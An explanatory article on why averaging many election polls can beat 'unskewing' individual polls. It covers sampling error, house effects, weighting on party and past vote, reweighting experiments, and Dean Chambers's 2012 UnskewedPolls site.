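# "Unskewing" opinion polls: why averaging many polls can beat judging each poll's methods

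## What does a poll measure, and what is a polling average?

To "unskew" an opinion poll is to alter its published result to correct a suspected bias. The word entered American politics during the 2012 presidential campaign, when some supporters of the Republican candidate, Mitt Romney, recalculated polls that showed President Barack Obama ahead. People on every side dispute polls in much the same way, usually by criticizing a pollster's methods. They might say that the pollster reached too many Democrats or too few voters without a degree, or guessed badly at who would turn out. Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the website FiveThirtyEight, is the best-known advocate of setting most of these disputes aside, combining many polls and measuring how far individual polls differ from the rest. Whether that is good advice depends largely on what kind of error polls contain.

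### Samples and the margin of error

An election poll estimates how a large population would vote by asking a small part of it. If the pollster picks respondents at random, so that every voter has the same chance of selection, each candidate's support in the sample will usually be close to their support in the population, and we can use probability theory to calculate how close it is likely to be. A poll's accuracy depends heavily on the number of people interviewed but hardly on the size of the population, so a poll of 1,000 people is about as accurate for the United States as for Ohio.

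Suppose a pollster interviews 1,000 people and half of them back a candidate. The typical chance error in that share, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of respondents. Here that is √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give a share within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, which here is 3.1 points. This is the "plus or minus 3 points" margin of error reported with many polls. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin requires four times as many interviews.

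That figure applies to one candidate's share. Readers mostly care about the lead, and there the margin is about twice as large. In a two-way race, whatever chance adds to one candidate it takes from the other, so if the sample has the first candidate 2 points too high, it has the second 2 points too low and the lead is wrong by 4. In symbols, the lead is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and any error in p counts double. Three points become six. (Undecided voters and minor candidates loosen the link a little. With the top two at 48% and 43%, the margin on the lead comes to 5.9 points instead of 6.2.)

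Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* gives an example in which a Republican leads by 5 points in a poll of this size. That result is compatible with anything from a Democratic lead of 1 to a Republican lead of 11. If the next poll has the Republican ahead by 8, the apparent 3-point gain has a margin of error of about 8 points, because both polls contribute chance error. Margins are also larger for subgroups within a poll. A national sample of about 1,000 might include 160 Hispanic respondents, and the margin of error on the lead among them would be 16 points. Complaints about polls often begin with an odd-looking figure for a subgroup like this, but a sample that small can easily produce one by chance.

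Some whole polls will also look odd. Pew Research Center counted 590 national polls of the 2012 Obama–Romney race. At the 95% confidence level, about 30 of them should have fallen outside their stated margins of error by chance alone, so an outlier is weak evidence that a pollster did anything wrong.

All of this concerns sampling error, the chance error that comes from asking only some people. The published margin covers only this error, which is why Courtney Kennedy, then Pew's director of survey research, called it a "fatally flawed metric" in Undark's *In Fallout Over Polls, ‘Margin of Error’ Gets New Scrutiny* (2020). It leaves out the errors that arise when voters have no chance of being selected, refuse to take part, misunderstand the question or misreport what they think. According to Pew Research Center's *Key things to know about U.S. election polling in 2024* (2024), several studies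 found that the average total error is close to twice what the stated margin implies. The margin on the lead would then be about 12 points instead of 6.

### Bias and variance

Polls have two kinds of error, variance and bias, and the dispute about unskewing depends on the difference between them. Variance measures how widely repeated polls scatter around their average. Bias is the distance between that average and the true value.

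Suppose the true lead is 4 points. One pollster runs five polls and gets leads of 1, 7, 3, 6 and 3. Another gets 6, 7, 7, 8 and 7. The first pollster's results vary more, but they average exactly 4, so the bias is zero. The second pollster's results average 7, a bias of 3 points. Statisticians often combine spread and bias in the average squared error, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. This is 4.8 + 0 = 4.8 for the first pollster and 0.4 + 9 = 9.4 for the second. By this measure, the second pollster's error is about twice as large, even though its results are more consistent.

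The first pollster's five results average 4, which is the right answer. The second pollster's average 7, and a hundred more polls done the same way would still average 7. Before the election, a reader can see the scatter in each set of results but can't see the bias, because nobody knows that the truth is 4 until the votes are counted.

Much of a pollster's work is trying to remove bias, which often increases variance. College graduates answer surveys more readily than other people do, so a sample might be half graduates when the electorate is 40% graduates. Weighting corrects this by counting each graduate as 0.8 of a person and everyone else as 1.2. If the 40% is right, and the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not, this removes the bias. The margin of error grows somewhat because some respondents now count more than others. A likely-voter model is the pollster's rule for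 deciding who will vote and how much each respondent counts. Pollsters need some such rule because roughly a third of eligible Americans sit out even presidential elections, and many of them tell interviewers that they will vote.

Choices like these differ from firm to firm and produce house effects. A house effect is a polling firm's steady tendency to show better numbers for one side than other firms do. *Which polls are biased toward Harris or Trump?*, published in Silver's newsletter, Silver Bulletin, 39 days before the 2024 election, lists these effects. For the lead of Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate, it puts Rasmussen Reports at −2.6 points, Ipsos at +1.9, and the New York Times/Siena College poll at almost exactly zero. Even if Rasmussen and Ipsos surveyed the same country on the same day with no sampling error, their results would be expected to differ by 4.5 points.

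An analyst measures a house effect during the campaign by comparing a firm's polls with other polls. People use "house effect" and "bias" interchangeably, but to a statistician, bias is distance from the truth. A firm with a large house effect can therefore turn out to be right.

### Polling averages and the people who made them familiar

A polling average is one estimate made from many polls. The simplest kind is the mean of the latest results. Nathaniel Rakich (2026), in *A field guide to 2026 election forecasts*, gives the example of Decision Desk HQ, an election-data company that includes nearly every public poll and doesn't adjust for quality or house effects. Most other sites give more weight to recent polls and better pollsters, and some also adjust each firm's numbers to offset its house effect. Rakich distinguishes averages from forecasts, which readers often confuse. An average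 estimates current opinion, while a forecast adds other information, such as fundraising or a state's past voting, to estimate each candidate's probability of winning. For example, a candidate with 51% in the polls may have a 75% chance of winning.

Pooling results this way is much older than election websites. Simply Statistics' *Some academic thoughts on the poll aggregators* (2012) describes it as a version of meta-analysis, which combines the results of separate studies, and credits averaging as the main reason for FiveThirtyEight's success. RealClearPolitics began publishing polling averages in 2002. In 2004, Sam Wang, a neuroscientist at Princeton, started combining state polls into a daily estimate of the electoral vote, the state-by-state count that decides the presidency. Wang's *Origins of Presidential poll aggregation* explains that he took the median lead from each state's last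 three polls, or from a week's worth if that gave him more. A median is the middle value, so one outlying poll can barely move it, and Wang did not need to estimate each firm's bias. His *The Virtues of the L.A. Times Poll* (2016) suggests a similar rule of thumb for reading a poll, which is to find two others and take the median, because each poll reflects one pollster's professional judgment.

Silver came to politics from baseball statistics and launched FiveThirtyEight, named after the 538 members of the Electoral College, in March 2008. He complained at the time, according to Poynter (2008), that journalists treated every new poll as news in itself although polls are "not terrifically accurate instruments." One website listed at least 45 hobbyists doing similar work that year, but FiveThirtyEight quickly became the most popular. The New York Times licensed it from 2010, the sports network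 ESPN bought it in 2013, and in 2018 it moved to ABC News, which, like ESPN, belongs to Disney.

Silver left FiveThirtyEight in 2023 and took his models with him (Nieman Lab, *Disney is shrinking FiveThirtyEight and Nate Silver and his models are leaving*, 2023). ABC News closed what remained of the site in March 2025, cutting about 15 jobs (Research Live, *Polling website FiveThirtyEight closes*).

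Silver Bulletin and FiftyPlusOne continue FiveThirtyEight's work. Silver Bulletin calls its polling averages a "direct descendant" of the methods Silver designed for FiveThirtyEight. FiftyPlusOne belongs to G. Elliott Morris, Mary Radcliffe and Katie Marriner, who worked at FiveThirtyEight after or alongside Silver. Both sites published forecasts of the November 2026 midterm elections. According to *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026), they gave the Democrats a 96% and a 98% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Democrats won, but this was easy to predict, since every other forecaster Morris tracked put their chance at 84% or higher.

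### The argument, and the trouble with it

In October 2012 the Star Tribune, a Minneapolis newspaper, ran a column that showed the problem with selecting polls, using ten national surveys released on the same Monday. Counting only Obama's three best polls put him ahead by 3 points, and counting only Romney's three best put Romney ahead by 2. Few people cherry-pick that openly. More often they dismiss two or three polls as outliers and accept the rest, but even that was enough to change the leader. A Democrat who dropped Romney's three best polls had Obama up by 1.3 points, and a Republican who dropped Obama's three best had Romney up by 1.

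According to the column, almost every poll has something one can object to, and the objections "often have some truth in them." The problem is looking for faults only in polls with unwelcome results, which can make even a sound criticism misleading.

Experts do this too. Late in the 2004 campaign, Wang reasoned that undecided voters would turn against the incumbent, as they had in earlier elections, and added 1.5 points to John Kerry's margin in every state. His forecast was then 283 electoral votes for Kerry and 255 for George W. Bush. His unadjusted medians gave Bush 286 and Kerry 252, the actual result. The exact match was partly luck, and one election is limited evidence, but Wang stopped making the adjustment after that. He concluded that even people who are good with numbers let their hopes affect how they read polls.

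Averaging can beat judging each poll's methods even if methods matter and some polls are better than others. A reader who spots a questionable choice rarely knows how many points it moves the lead, or even in which direction once the pollster's other choices are taken into account. Other pollsters will have chosen differently, so some of these errors cancel in an average. If a firm consistently leans to one side, an analyst can measure the lean from its results and subtract it without knowing the cause. Past elections then show how far averages tend to miss, and so how much error to allow for after these corrections. On this view, a reader who corrects polls by hand replaces an error of known typical size with one of unknown size that probably leans towards the result he wants.

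Polls can all be wrong in the same direction. Wang estimated that his 2004 method was precise to within half a point on the national lead, but he assumed that pollsters are accurate in the aggregate, and sometimes they are not. By his figures, national polls on the eve of the 2000 election had Bush ahead by an average of 2.5 points, but Al Gore won the popular vote by 0.5. In Nevada in 2010, Senator Harry Reid trailed in the last eight polls and won by more than 5 points. Analysts blamed pollsters for reaching too few Hispanic voters and too few people who had only a cell phone. A critic could have pointed out this fault of method beforehand, but averaging the eight polls could not have corrected it.

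House-effect adjustments can't correct a lean that every firm shares. Silver Bulletin measures each firm against a trend line built from the polls, with better-rated firms counting for more. If every firm leans 3 points towards the Democrats, the trend line does too, and each firm's measured house effect is zero. Before election day, only evidence from outside the published results could reveal the lean, such as an argument about who answers polls and how pollsters weight the respondents.

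An unskewer could correct an error that polls might share, but would need to know its direction, because shifting an average the wrong way makes it worse. Pew Research Center notes that over the longer run, polls showed no particular pattern of favouring one party. But many polls underestimated Donald Trump in both 2016 and 2020, and two misses in the same direction can tempt people to correct for a third in advance.

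## Which choices does a pollster make, and how far do they move the result?

Two pollsters who start from the same interviews can publish leads several points apart. A few researchers have shown this by giving one set of interviews to several analysts, or by weighting one set in several ways themselves, and comparing the resulting leads. A pollster has to decide how to contact people and where to find them, which characteristics to weight on and what share each group should have, what to do with undecided respondents, and whom to count as a voter. Each decision reduces one kind of error and usually adds a little of another.

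### Reaching people and drawing the sample

Few Americans answer polls any more. Morris's *All polls are models now* (2026) reports that Pew Research Center's telephone response rate fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. It also cites an estimate by Peter Enns and Joey Marshall, of the polling company Verasight, that even the most rigorous surveys now have response rates between 1.6% and 3.4%. Many pollsters therefore combine several ways of contacting people. For a Fox News poll in September 2025, 638 people talked to an interviewer on a cellphone, 119 talked on a landline and 247 followed a link in a text message.

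Mixing methods brings in people who ignore one channel but answer another. It also mixes two kinds of answer, because people may be franker online than with an interviewer. Pew Research Center's *Why and how we're weighting surveys for past presidential vote* suggests that people find it easier online to admit that they backed a losing candidate or didn't vote. Following up with people who don't respond also helps, but it takes time. For its annual benchmark survey, which is too slow to track a campaign, Pew mails an invitation, sends a paper questionnaire to those who don't respond and offers a phone number. According to Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), this produced 5,511 responses, nearly half of them on paper, between January 30 and June 18.

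The pollster also needs a source of people to contact. Dialling random numbers gives everyone with a phone a chance of selection, but reaches many people who won't vote. A voter file, a list of registered voters, shows who voted in past elections, but some entries are out of date or have the wrong phone number. Opt-in panels, whose members signed up on a website, are cheap but exclude anyone who hasn't signed up. They also attract fake respondents, some of them run by AI. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, warns that the fakes particularly distort estimates for Hispanic adults and young people. Removing them generally improves the data, but Atske (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, reports that no single method does so reliably. Panels recruited at random avoid much of this problem, but their members answer surveys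 repeatedly and may start to think about politics differently from people who don't.

Random selection made little difference to the accuracy of polls in 2024. Morris reports an analysis by Enns and three colleagues, which found that polls with random samples missed the Trump–Harris margin by 3.3 points on average and other polls by 4.1. Among the other polls, those from firms that disclose their methods or deposit their data in a public archive missed by 2.3. Enns works for Verasight, so he has an interest in the answer. A high response rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The American National Election Study, an academic survey with a random sample, got a response from 36.7% of the people it approached in 2020. It had Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, and he won by 4.5.

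### Weighting variables and targets

Because so few people answer, pollsters rely heavily on weighting, which can correct only for differences they measure. Pew Research Center (2018) tried three weighting techniques on more than 30,000 opt-in interviews, first with basic demographics and then with political measures added. The choice of variables mattered far more than the technique, but even the best procedure removed only about 30% of the original bias.

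Weighting can even make a sample less representative. Enns and Marshall give the example of a sample with too few people with less education, where the ones who did respond are unusually interested in politics. Counting them more heavily corrects the education mix but gives politically interested people even more influence.

Weighting also increases variance. The design effect is the variance of a weighted estimate divided by the variance of an estimate from an unweighted sample of the same size. A common approximation is the average of the squared weights divided by the square of the average weight. In the earlier example, graduates made up half the sample and had a weight of 0.8, while the other half had a weight of 1.2. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is (0.64 + 1.44)/2, so the design effect is only 1.04, and 1,000 interviews are as precise as about 960 unweighted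 ones. *Disentangling Bias and Variance in Election Polls* (Shirani-Mehr et al., 2018) puts the increase in the standard error at 30% for some leading polls. This implies a design effect of 1.3², or 1.69, which makes 1,000 interviews as precise as about 590 unweighted ones.

Each variable needs a target. The Census Bureau supplies good ones for age, race and education, but no government survey measures party identification, so pollsters take that target from another poll. In 2024 they could use Pew's benchmark (33% Democrats, 32% Republicans) or Gallup's (28% Democrats, 31% Republicans). Party identification also changes, and an old target would hide a real shift, so YouGov, a large online pollster, generally avoids weighting to current party identification. But if a pollster leaves party out, the lead can shift just because one party's supporters become more willing to respond.

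*Weighting Polls on Party Affiliation and Past Vote* (Keeter and Kennedy, 2026) reports that almost 70% of national polls in 2024 weighted on party affiliation, past vote or both. Pollsters have argued about the practice since at least 2012, when Pew opposed it.

### How past-vote weighting works

Recalled vote, meaning how respondents say they voted last time, is a powerful weighting variable because most people vote for the same party from one presidential election to the next and the last result is known. In a May 2026 poll for the news site Puck, 50% of those who had voted in 2024 said they had chosen Harris and 47% said Trump. Trump actually won by 49.8% to 48.3%. To make the sample match that result, a pollster would count each Harris voter as 0.97 of a person (48.3/50) and each Trump voter as 1.06 (49.8/47). If 95% of each group still back the same side and the rest have switched,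 this weighting moves the lead by about 4 points towards the Republicans.

The correction is right if the sample has too many Harris voters. But if the sample was fine and some Trump voters have forgotten how they voted or would prefer not to say, the correction gives too much weight to those who do report voting for Trump, and the poll leans Republican. The error can also go the other way, when people falsely remember voting for the winner.

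A panel reduces this recall bias. Straight after the election, Pew asks most of its panelists how they voted, and it checks official records to see whether they did vote. When Pew added past vote to its weights in June 2025, 182 of 184 estimates changed by a point or less. Pew was already weighting on party, which carries much of the same information.

The other danger is that the electorate changes. *An Evaluation of the 2024 General Election Polls* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025), a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), warns that forcing a sample to match the last electorate can build that electorate into the new poll. Many people who had skipped the 2020 election voted in 2024, and they were more Republican than many pollsters expected. A target based on the 2020 vote contains no information about them. Past-vote weighting also makes different firms'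 results more similar. The COVID States Project, a survey project run by university researchers, points out that an average of such polls partly reflects the assumptions they share.

### Undecided people and likely voters

Suppose a poll has the leading candidate on 48% and the other on 43%, with 9% undecided. If the undecided voters split evenly, the lead stays at 5 points. If the pollster drops them and rescales the rest to 100%, the lead becomes 5.5 points. If they break two to one for the candidate who is behind, the result is 51 to 49, a lead of 2 points. A pollster who reports them as undecided leaves the reader to guess how they will vote. Pressing them for an answer reduces their number but may record preferences they don't really have.

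The last choice is the likely-voter model, which estimates who will vote. Some pollsters rely on people's stated intentions, which pick up new enthusiasm, though Dimock notes that people tend to report what they hope to do. Others check who has voted before, which guards against wishful answers but can miss first-time voters. Pollsters can also count only people above a cut-off, or weight each person by their probability of voting.

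The effect varies widely. AAPOR's review of the 2016 polls found it generally small and inconsistent. But *The Likely Voter Screen* (Cowan, 2026) examines an Economist/YouGov poll of September 2026 in which the Democrats' lead grew from 8 points among registered voters (45% to 37%) to 15 among likely voters (53% to 38%). Fewer likely voters were undecided, but that explains little of the change, because the lead still grows by 6.7 points when only the two parties' supporters are counted.

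A likely-voter model also does not always help the same party. In *Non-voters lean Democratic again*, Morris (2026) uses Pew's benchmark surveys to show that non-voters leaned Republican by 4 points in 2024 and Democratic by 12 in 2026. Removing habitual non-voters would therefore tend to help Democrats in 2024 and hurt them in 2026. Yet the YouGov screen helped Democrats by 7 points in 2026.

Among the firms that described their methods to Pasek and colleagues, those using detailed turnout models or registration records were somewhat more accurate in 2024 than those relying on what respondents said. Assigning each respondent a probability of voting also worked better than using a cut-off.

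### One Florida sample, five results

In September 2016, The Upshot (2016), the New York Times's data section, tested how much these decisions matter. It and Siena College had polled 867 likely Florida voters by telephone, sampled from the voter file, and found Hillary Clinton ahead of Trump by 1 point. The Upshot gave the raw data to four outside teams and asked each to estimate the result.

| Team | Weighted on party registration? | Main basis for choosing likely voters | Result |
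|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Franklin | No | Said they were "almost certain" to vote | Clinton +3 |
| Patrick Ruffini | Yes | Voting history | Clinton +1 |
| Margie Omero, Robert Green and Adam Rosenblatt | Yes | Everyone except the 7% who said they were unlikely to vote | Clinton +4 |
| Sam Corbett-Davies, Andrew Gelman and David Rothschild | Yes, through a statistical model | Voting history | Trump +1 |

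The results spanned 5 points, and none of that spread was sampling error, since everyone used the same interviews. Gelman (2016), in *Trump +1 in Florida*, at first found this surprisingly large and then changed his mind. The standard deviation of the estimates is only about 2 points on the lead, while the standard error from sampling 867 people is about 3.4 points, so for a single poll of this size, sampling error still mattered more than the pollsters' choices.

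Gelman attributed his team's result to its correction for party registration, since the sample had more registered Democrats than he expected in the electorate. But Ruffini's and Omero's teams also weighted on party registration, and Omero's had the largest Clinton lead. Her team kept nearly all respondents, while Gelman's used voting history to decide who was likely to vote, which generally gave Trump better numbers in this exercise. A critic who knew only that a team had weighted on party registration couldn't have guessed which candidate it would show ahead.

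Trump won Florida by 1.2 points, so Gelman's team came closest. This doesn't prove its method was the best, because the interviews ended eight weeks before the election and opinion may have moved. All five analyses were sensible, and the Times concluded that readers should average polls and worry less about single ones.

### One national survey, leads from 0.9 to 9

In *Poll results depend on pollster choices as much as voters' decisions* (2024), Vanderbilt University political scientist Josh Clinton did all the reweighting himself. He used an online survey of 1,924 registered voters from October 7–14, 2024. He dropped the 3.2% who were undecided and those with missing demographic data, which left 1,718 people. Before any weighting, Harris led by 6 points.

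| Weighting | Harris's lead | With a likely-voter weight added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 | – |
| Demographics of 2016 voters | 7.3 | – |
| Demographics of 2022 voters | 8.8 | – |
| Demographics of 2020 voters | 9.0 | – |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 15% new voters | 6.7 | 6.9 |
| 2020 demographics and 2020 vote, 5% new voters | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| 2020 demographics and Pew's party target | 3.9 | 4.3 |
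| 2020 demographics and Gallup's party target | 0.9 | 1.3 |

Choosing between two reputable sources for the party target changed the lead by 3 points. The likely-voter weight, which was based on how likely people said they were to vote, never changed it by more than 0.4 points.

Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 points, so every version in the table overstated Harris's margin, by between 2.4 and 10.5 points. Averaging them would have left most of that error in place. Josh Clinton had warned that no weighting scheme works if the people in a group who take the poll differ from those who don't. The new voters look like an example. A quarter of his sample hadn't voted in 2020, and they favoured Harris by 58% to 42%, although people who sat out 2020 and then voted in 2024 leaned Republican, according to Pasek and colleagues. Allowing for more new voters was reasonable, but it made the estimate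 worse.

Pasek and colleagues did something similar with 56 samples that polling firms had shared with them. Unweighted, the samples overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Demographic weighting cut this to 5.5 points. Also weighting by 2020 vote, in the samples that recorded it, cut it to 3.4, less than half the unweighted figure.

### The same Democratic lead under four party targets

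Morris's *Democrats' edge in midterms polling depends on how pollsters weight by party*, from July 2026, applies this kind of test to his own poll. Verasight conducts the poll for Morris's newsletter, Strength In Numbers, and decides the methods. It weights the sample to match census demographics, the 2024 presidential result and a party target, which is the average of Pew's last three annual benchmarks. Morris worked out the weights from the published figures and replaced the party target. He then recalculated the generic ballot, the question of which party's candidate people prefer for the House of Representatives, among registered voters in the May, June and July polls.

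The party target depends on how a pollster counts independents who lean towards a party. Verasight counts them as independents, which in Pew's 2026 figures gives 29% Democrats, 28% Republicans and 44% independents. Pew counts leaners with their party, which gives 47% Democrats, 43% Republicans and 10% independents. A pollster can also treat Democratic leaners and Republican leaners as separate groups, for five groups in all.

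| Party target | 2024 vote target | Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|
| Three groups, average of 2023–2025 (as published) | Kept | 7.1 |
| Three groups, 2026 | Kept | 7.9 |
| Leaners counted with their party, 2026 | Kept | 8.7 |
| Five groups, 2026 | Kept | 9.2 |
| Three groups, 2026 | Dropped | 10.0 |

The first increase comes only from newer data. The old target had 0.7 points more Republicans than Democrats, while the new one has about a point more Democrats than Republicans. The increase to 9.2 comes from the leaners. Among all adults, Verasight's July sample had 13% who leaned Democratic, 10% who leaned Republican and 16% with no lean, while Pew had 19%, 15% and 10%. Matching Pew's five groups raises the weight of both groups of leaners by about half and cuts the weight of pure independents by more than a third. It also lowers the Republican share by about 3 points.

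Dropping the 2024 vote target has the biggest effect. With the same 2026 party target, the Democratic lead is 7.9 points with the vote target and 10.0 without it. To see why, suppose a new party target moves 3% of the sample's weight from Republicans to independents, and that 95% of the Republicans and half of the independents had voted for Trump. Trump's recalled share of the vote then falls by 1.35 points and Harris's rises by the same amount, so the recalled margin moves 2.7 points towards Harris. With a vote target, the weighting program has to correct this shift while still meeting the party target, so it gives more weight to independents who voted for Trump until the sample matches the 2024 result again. Most of those people still prefer Republicans, so most of the Democratic gain disappears. Without the vote target, the recalled 2024 vote in Morris's data shifted from about 1 point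 for Trump to 2 points for Harris, even though Trump won the election.

However, the vote target relies on people's memories of how they voted. If disillusioned Trump voters had stopped admitting to their vote, those who still did would be his most loyal supporters, and weighting them up would understate the Democrats. In August 2026 Morris tested for this with a formula that predicts a person's 2024 vote from characteristics such as demographics and geography. He applied it to respondents who said they had voted for Trump. If only his strongest supporters still admitted it, their average predicted support for him should have risen since May 2025. Instead it had fallen by 0.4 points, well within the margin of error. The test can't detect loyalty unrelated to demographics or location, so the result is reassuring but not conclusive.

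The extra weighting made the estimates slightly less precise. In a typical monthly poll, the design effect rose from about 1.04 to about 1.15. This means 1,500 interviews were as precise as about 1,300 unweighted ones, down from about 1,440 (Morris puts the loss at roughly 125 respondents), and the margin of error was about 5% wider. Pew's benchmark is also a survey with a margin of error, so Morris repeated each calculation 500 times with slightly different party targets. With both sources of error included, the margin of error on the lead was 2.9 points for the three-group versions, 3.2 with leaners counted in their parties and 3.4 with five groups. All the results from 7.1 to 9.2 differ by less than those margins, but they come from the same interviews, so the differences are due to the weighting and not to chance.

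Morris then asked which target would have worked best in the past. He took the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey of about 60,000 people, and weighted its 2020 and 2024 editions to demographics alone and then to each kind of party target as well. He reports Trump's share of the two-party vote. Converted into errors on the lead, all of them in the Democrats' favour, the results are:

| Weighting | Error in 2020 | Error in 2024 |
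|---|---|---|
| Demographics only | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| With three party groups | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| With leaners counted in their party | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| With five party groups | 4.6 | 1.4 |

Weighting on demographics alone would have left very large errors in both 2020 and 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (Chooi, 2026) finds that the poll's 2024 edition underrepresented Trump voters even though its designers had matched the sample to the adult population. Adding a party target removed more than half of the error in each year. Measuring the leaners removed another 3 points in 2024 but almost nothing in 2020. Morris concludes that pollsters should weight on party but that the finer targets are unproven, which seems right because the evidence comes from two elections, both with Trump on the ballot. *A First Look at Polling Performance in 2026* (Keeter, 2026) reports that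 the 2026 polls understated the Democrats' advantage, but that result was not available in July.

### Objecting to a single choice

A finer party target moved the lead about 3 points towards Trump in the 2024 back-test and 1.3 points towards the Democrats in July 2026. The method was the same, but its effect depended on how the leaners in each sample differed from the leaners in Pew's benchmark. Someone reading only the published result and a note on the weighting could not know how they differed.

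Correcting a real fault can make a poll less accurate. Josh Clinton's raw sample was half women, while women made up 53% of the 2020 electorate. A critic could fairly have said that it had too few women and that its demographics needed adjusting. Adjusting them raised Harris's lead from 6 points to 9, and the error from 7.5 points to 10.5. Too many of the people who answered supported Harris, and the demographic faults had offset part of that larger error.

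Pasek and colleagues found that, in the 2024 polls, most major choices of method had little relationship to the size of the error, which gives readers little basis for preferring one poll's methods over another's. Polls that weighted on party identification or used detailed turnout models were slightly more accurate, but this may reflect the firms that use those methods, because a firm that does one thing carefully probably does others carefully too.

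Methods can still matter a lot in a particular race. In Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor in August 2026, the final polling average had Francesca Hong ahead by 20 points, and she lost by about 1. Morris obtained one pollster's interviews and reweighted them to match the voter file's record of who usually votes in an August primary, which cut the error from about 24 points in the raw data to about 10. Weighting on ideology as well moved Hong's margin by about 11 points, but there is no official count of how many liberals vote in a primary, so a pollster would have had to guess the target before the election.

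Morris could measure the fault's effect because he had the interviews and could recalculate the lead with different weights. He suggests that pollsters publish the lead under several reasonable sets of weights, which for his own poll would mean reporting a Democratic lead of 7 points under one set and 9 under another. Few pollsters do this. A reader who objects to a poll's party mix or turnout rule can nearly always find a defensible alternative, but usually has only the published lead, and without the interviews nobody can work out how the alternative would have changed it.

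## What was "unskewing" in 2012, and why did it fail?

In July 2012, Dean Chambers, a blogger in Duffield, Virginia, read an ABC News/Washington Post poll that he said "just didn't look right" because it had more Democrats than Republicans. He began recalculating national polls with what he considered the right number of each, using only the tables that polling firms publish because he didn't have the interviews. He put the results on a website called UnskewedPolls. By late September he had published 30 recalculated polls, according to BuzzFeed News' *Conservatives Embrace Alternate Polling Reality*, and over the previous month they had shown Romney ahead by 7 points or more. Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, recommended the site on Twitter, and the Drudge Report, a widely read conservative news site, linked to it.

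Chambers took his party shares from Rasmussen Reports, a firm whose polls often had more Republicans than others did. Rasmussen's latest figures were 37.6% Republicans, 33.3% Democrats and 29.2% independents. Chambers thought any poll with very different shares was wrong, and he suspected the television networks of deliberately interviewing too many Democrats to help Obama.

### How a new party split changes the leader

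In an invented poll, 36% of respondents are Democrats, 29% are Republicans and 35% are independents. In each party, 93% of supporters back their own candidate and 5% back the other, while independents prefer Romney by 49% to 43%. To match Rasmussen's figures, Chambers's method would give each group the weight in the last column.

| Group | Share of the poll | Obama | Romney | Rasmussen's share | Weight |
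|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 36% | 93% | 5% | 33.3% | 0.93 |
| Republicans | 29% | 5% | 93% | 37.6% | 1.30 |
| Independents | 35% | 43% | 49% | 29.2% | 0.83 |

As conducted, the poll has Obama on 50.0% (0.36 × 93 + 0.29 × 5 + 0.35 × 43) and Romney on 45.9%, an Obama lead of 4.1 points. With Rasmussen's party shares, Obama falls to 45.4% and Romney rises to 50.9%, a Romney lead of 5.5 points. Changing the party shares alone moves the lead by 9.6 points.

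Each party's supporters prefer their own candidate by 88 points, and independents prefer Romney by 6, so Obama's lead is 0.88 × (Democrats − Republicans) − 0.06 × independents, with each group's share in percentage points. Rasmussen had 4.3 points more Republicans than Democrats, which alone puts Romney ahead by 3.8, whatever balance of parties the original pollster found. If partisans are this loyal, only independents can change the result much. They would have to prefer Romney by about 12 points to produce the 7.4-point lead that Talking Points Memo's *Meet Dean Chambers, The Virginia Republican Who Is ‘Unskewing’ The Polls* found on the site in September.

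Chambers then replaced Rasmussen's figures with party shares from his own web poll. The targets he gave for that poll were 35.2% Democrats, 34.8% Republicans and 30.0% independents. Applying them to the invented poll gives Romney a lead of 1.4 points instead of 5.5.

### The reasoned case against the polls

Some people who doubted the polls had thought harder about it, including Dan McLaughlin, a conservative writer who had also started out in baseball statistics. He set out his reasons shortly before the election in Baseball Crank's *On Polling Models, Skewed & Unskewed*. He thought Chambers had the right idea but had carried it out badly. By then Chambers was weighting by ideology as well as party, but published poll tables almost never show how groups such as moderate independents plan to vote. Without those figures, McLaughlin pointed out, Chambers could be making the same correction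 twice.

McLaughlin's argument starts, like the formula, by dividing voters by party. Democrats and Republicans vote predictably, so a poll's result depends on how independents vote and on how many people of each party are in the sample. He thought the polls showed fairly clearly that Obama was on course to lose independents by double digits. The last three candidates to do that, Jimmy Carter in 1980, Walter Mondale and Michael Dukakis, all lost. He thought Obama could still win only if Democrats outnumbered Republicans by about as much as in 2008, 39% to 32%.

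Polls disagreed about that number, so McLaughlin turned to party registration, early and absentee voting, the elections held since 2008, and the party identification surveys of Rasmussen and Gallup. He thought all of this evidence pointed to a more Republican electorate than in 2008. Silver's model gave Obama a 77.4% chance of winning, but McLaughlin argued that a model built on poll results will reproduce any mistakes the pollsters make about turnout. Averaging works if those mistakes are random. He compared the forecasters to investors who had relied on models of mortgage securities built from data that did not go back far enough to include a collapse in house prices.

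This is a serious objection, because averaging can't remove an error that the polls share. McLaughlin also said he would have to re-examine his assumptions if Obama won, and few poll critics say what would count against them.

Results from Gallup, a respected pollster, partly supported Chambers. Gallup kept finding Romney ahead among likely voters, sometimes by a wide margin. The political scientists Best and Krueger traced this to the party balance. Gallup expected an electorate of 36% Republicans, 35% Democrats and 29% independents, while eight other major polls had 4 points more Democrats than Republicans on average, and none had more Republicans. In the invented poll, that 5-point difference in party balance would move the lead by 4.4 points. Gallup's figures came from the questions it used to decide who was likely to vote, whereas Chambers imposed his.

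### Why party identification made a poor target

Mark Blumenthal, a polling analyst, had seen the same argument in 2004 with the parties reversed. His reply to the unskewers, HuffPost's *'Unskewed Polls' Critics Miss Basics Of Party Identification* (2012), gives the figures. In August 2004, five national polls averaged 37% Democrats and 32% Republicans. A month later, after the party conventions, they averaged 33% Democrats and 35% Republicans. Many Democrats protested that the electorate could not have changed so much so quickly, and wanted pollsters to adjust their samples, which would have raised Kerry's numbers. In November the exit poll, a survey of people who have just voted, found 37% of each. If partisans were as loyal as in the invented example, a poll adjusted to the August balance would have been about 4 points too favourable to Kerry.

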